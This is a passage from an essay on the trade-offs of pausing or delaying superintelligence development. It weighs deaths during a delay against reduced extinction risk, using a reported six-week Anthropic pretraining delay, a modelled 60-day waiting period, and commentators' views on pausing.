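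For people now alive, whether waiting is worth the risk of a permanent ban depends on how much they would gain by waiting. If the AI risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, waiting 9.4 years raises their expected remaining life from 700 years to about 910. A permanent ban would leave them with 40, so waiting is still worthwhile if the chance of a permanent ban is below 24%. If the risk starts at 20%, the ideal wait is eight months and adds less than one year, so even a 1-in-1,000 chance of a permanent ban outweighs the gain.

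For humanity as a whole, a two-century ban on superintelligence would only be a delay, and a very small one on the figures in "Astronomical Waste". A permanent ban could itself be an existential catastrophe if most of humanity's potential depended on superintelligence. But to be permanent, the ban would have to outlast every government that enforced it and never be broken.

The pauses least likely to become permanent are also the shortest. A leading developer can use up its lead over its rivals on extra precautions. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it ends when a rival catches up. A government could impose a longer pause, and an international agreement could make it longer still. Strict worldwide enforcement would make such an agreement effective by leaving nowhere for AI development to continue, but this could also make the pause hard to end. Bostrom suggests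 that the United States and China might instead agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

A leading developer slowed down slightly in November 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes people can build it safely. But he also thinks developers are moving too fast to steer well.

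*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no safety incident had prompted the decision, and called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

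About seven million people die in six weeks. Delaying one training run by six weeks delays AI progress by less than six weeks, because the company's other research continues. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress, forecasts that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

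If the benefits of AI also arrive two and a half days later, about 425,000 people will die in the extra time. Even if we make the very generous assumption that superintelligence would have saved them all, reducing extinction risk by 1 in 19,000 would save as many lives in expectation, counting only people now alive. Better security and alignment could plausibly achieve that, although nobody has measured whether they will. Even a six-week delay to AI would add very little risk of natural extinction, at most about 1 in 750,000.

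The delay may also have set Anthropic back less than it seems. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that someone inside the company would probably expose the announcement if it were a cover for racing ahead.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for research on improving AI capabilities during the first 14 days after training. Amodei wants legislation to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waits of 14 and 60 days in the AI Futures Project's model. In the model, the 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and the 60-day wait by 126, because researchers can keep using the previous AI model,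 which is only slightly weaker. Both delays are far shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September.

If the AI risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, 126 days of extra work would lower it only to 19.3%, and two years would lower it to about 16%. If the most productive safety work happens just after a dangerous system exists, as Bostrom expects, the same 126 days could lower it to about 14%. A short delay at the right moment could therefore reduce the risk substantially, but would still leave it far above the 0.9% at which Binder's rule would allow a launch.

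In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) imagines someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He previously compared Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50, and now thinks 85 would have been closer. He wants the driver to stop. The comparison is convincing if the danger is as close as he thinks, but it leaves out people who are already ill and may die waiting for treatments that AI could help develop.

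Lifland also wants companies to stop, but accepts that they may have to start again. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement to slow down. If China refused and seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind.
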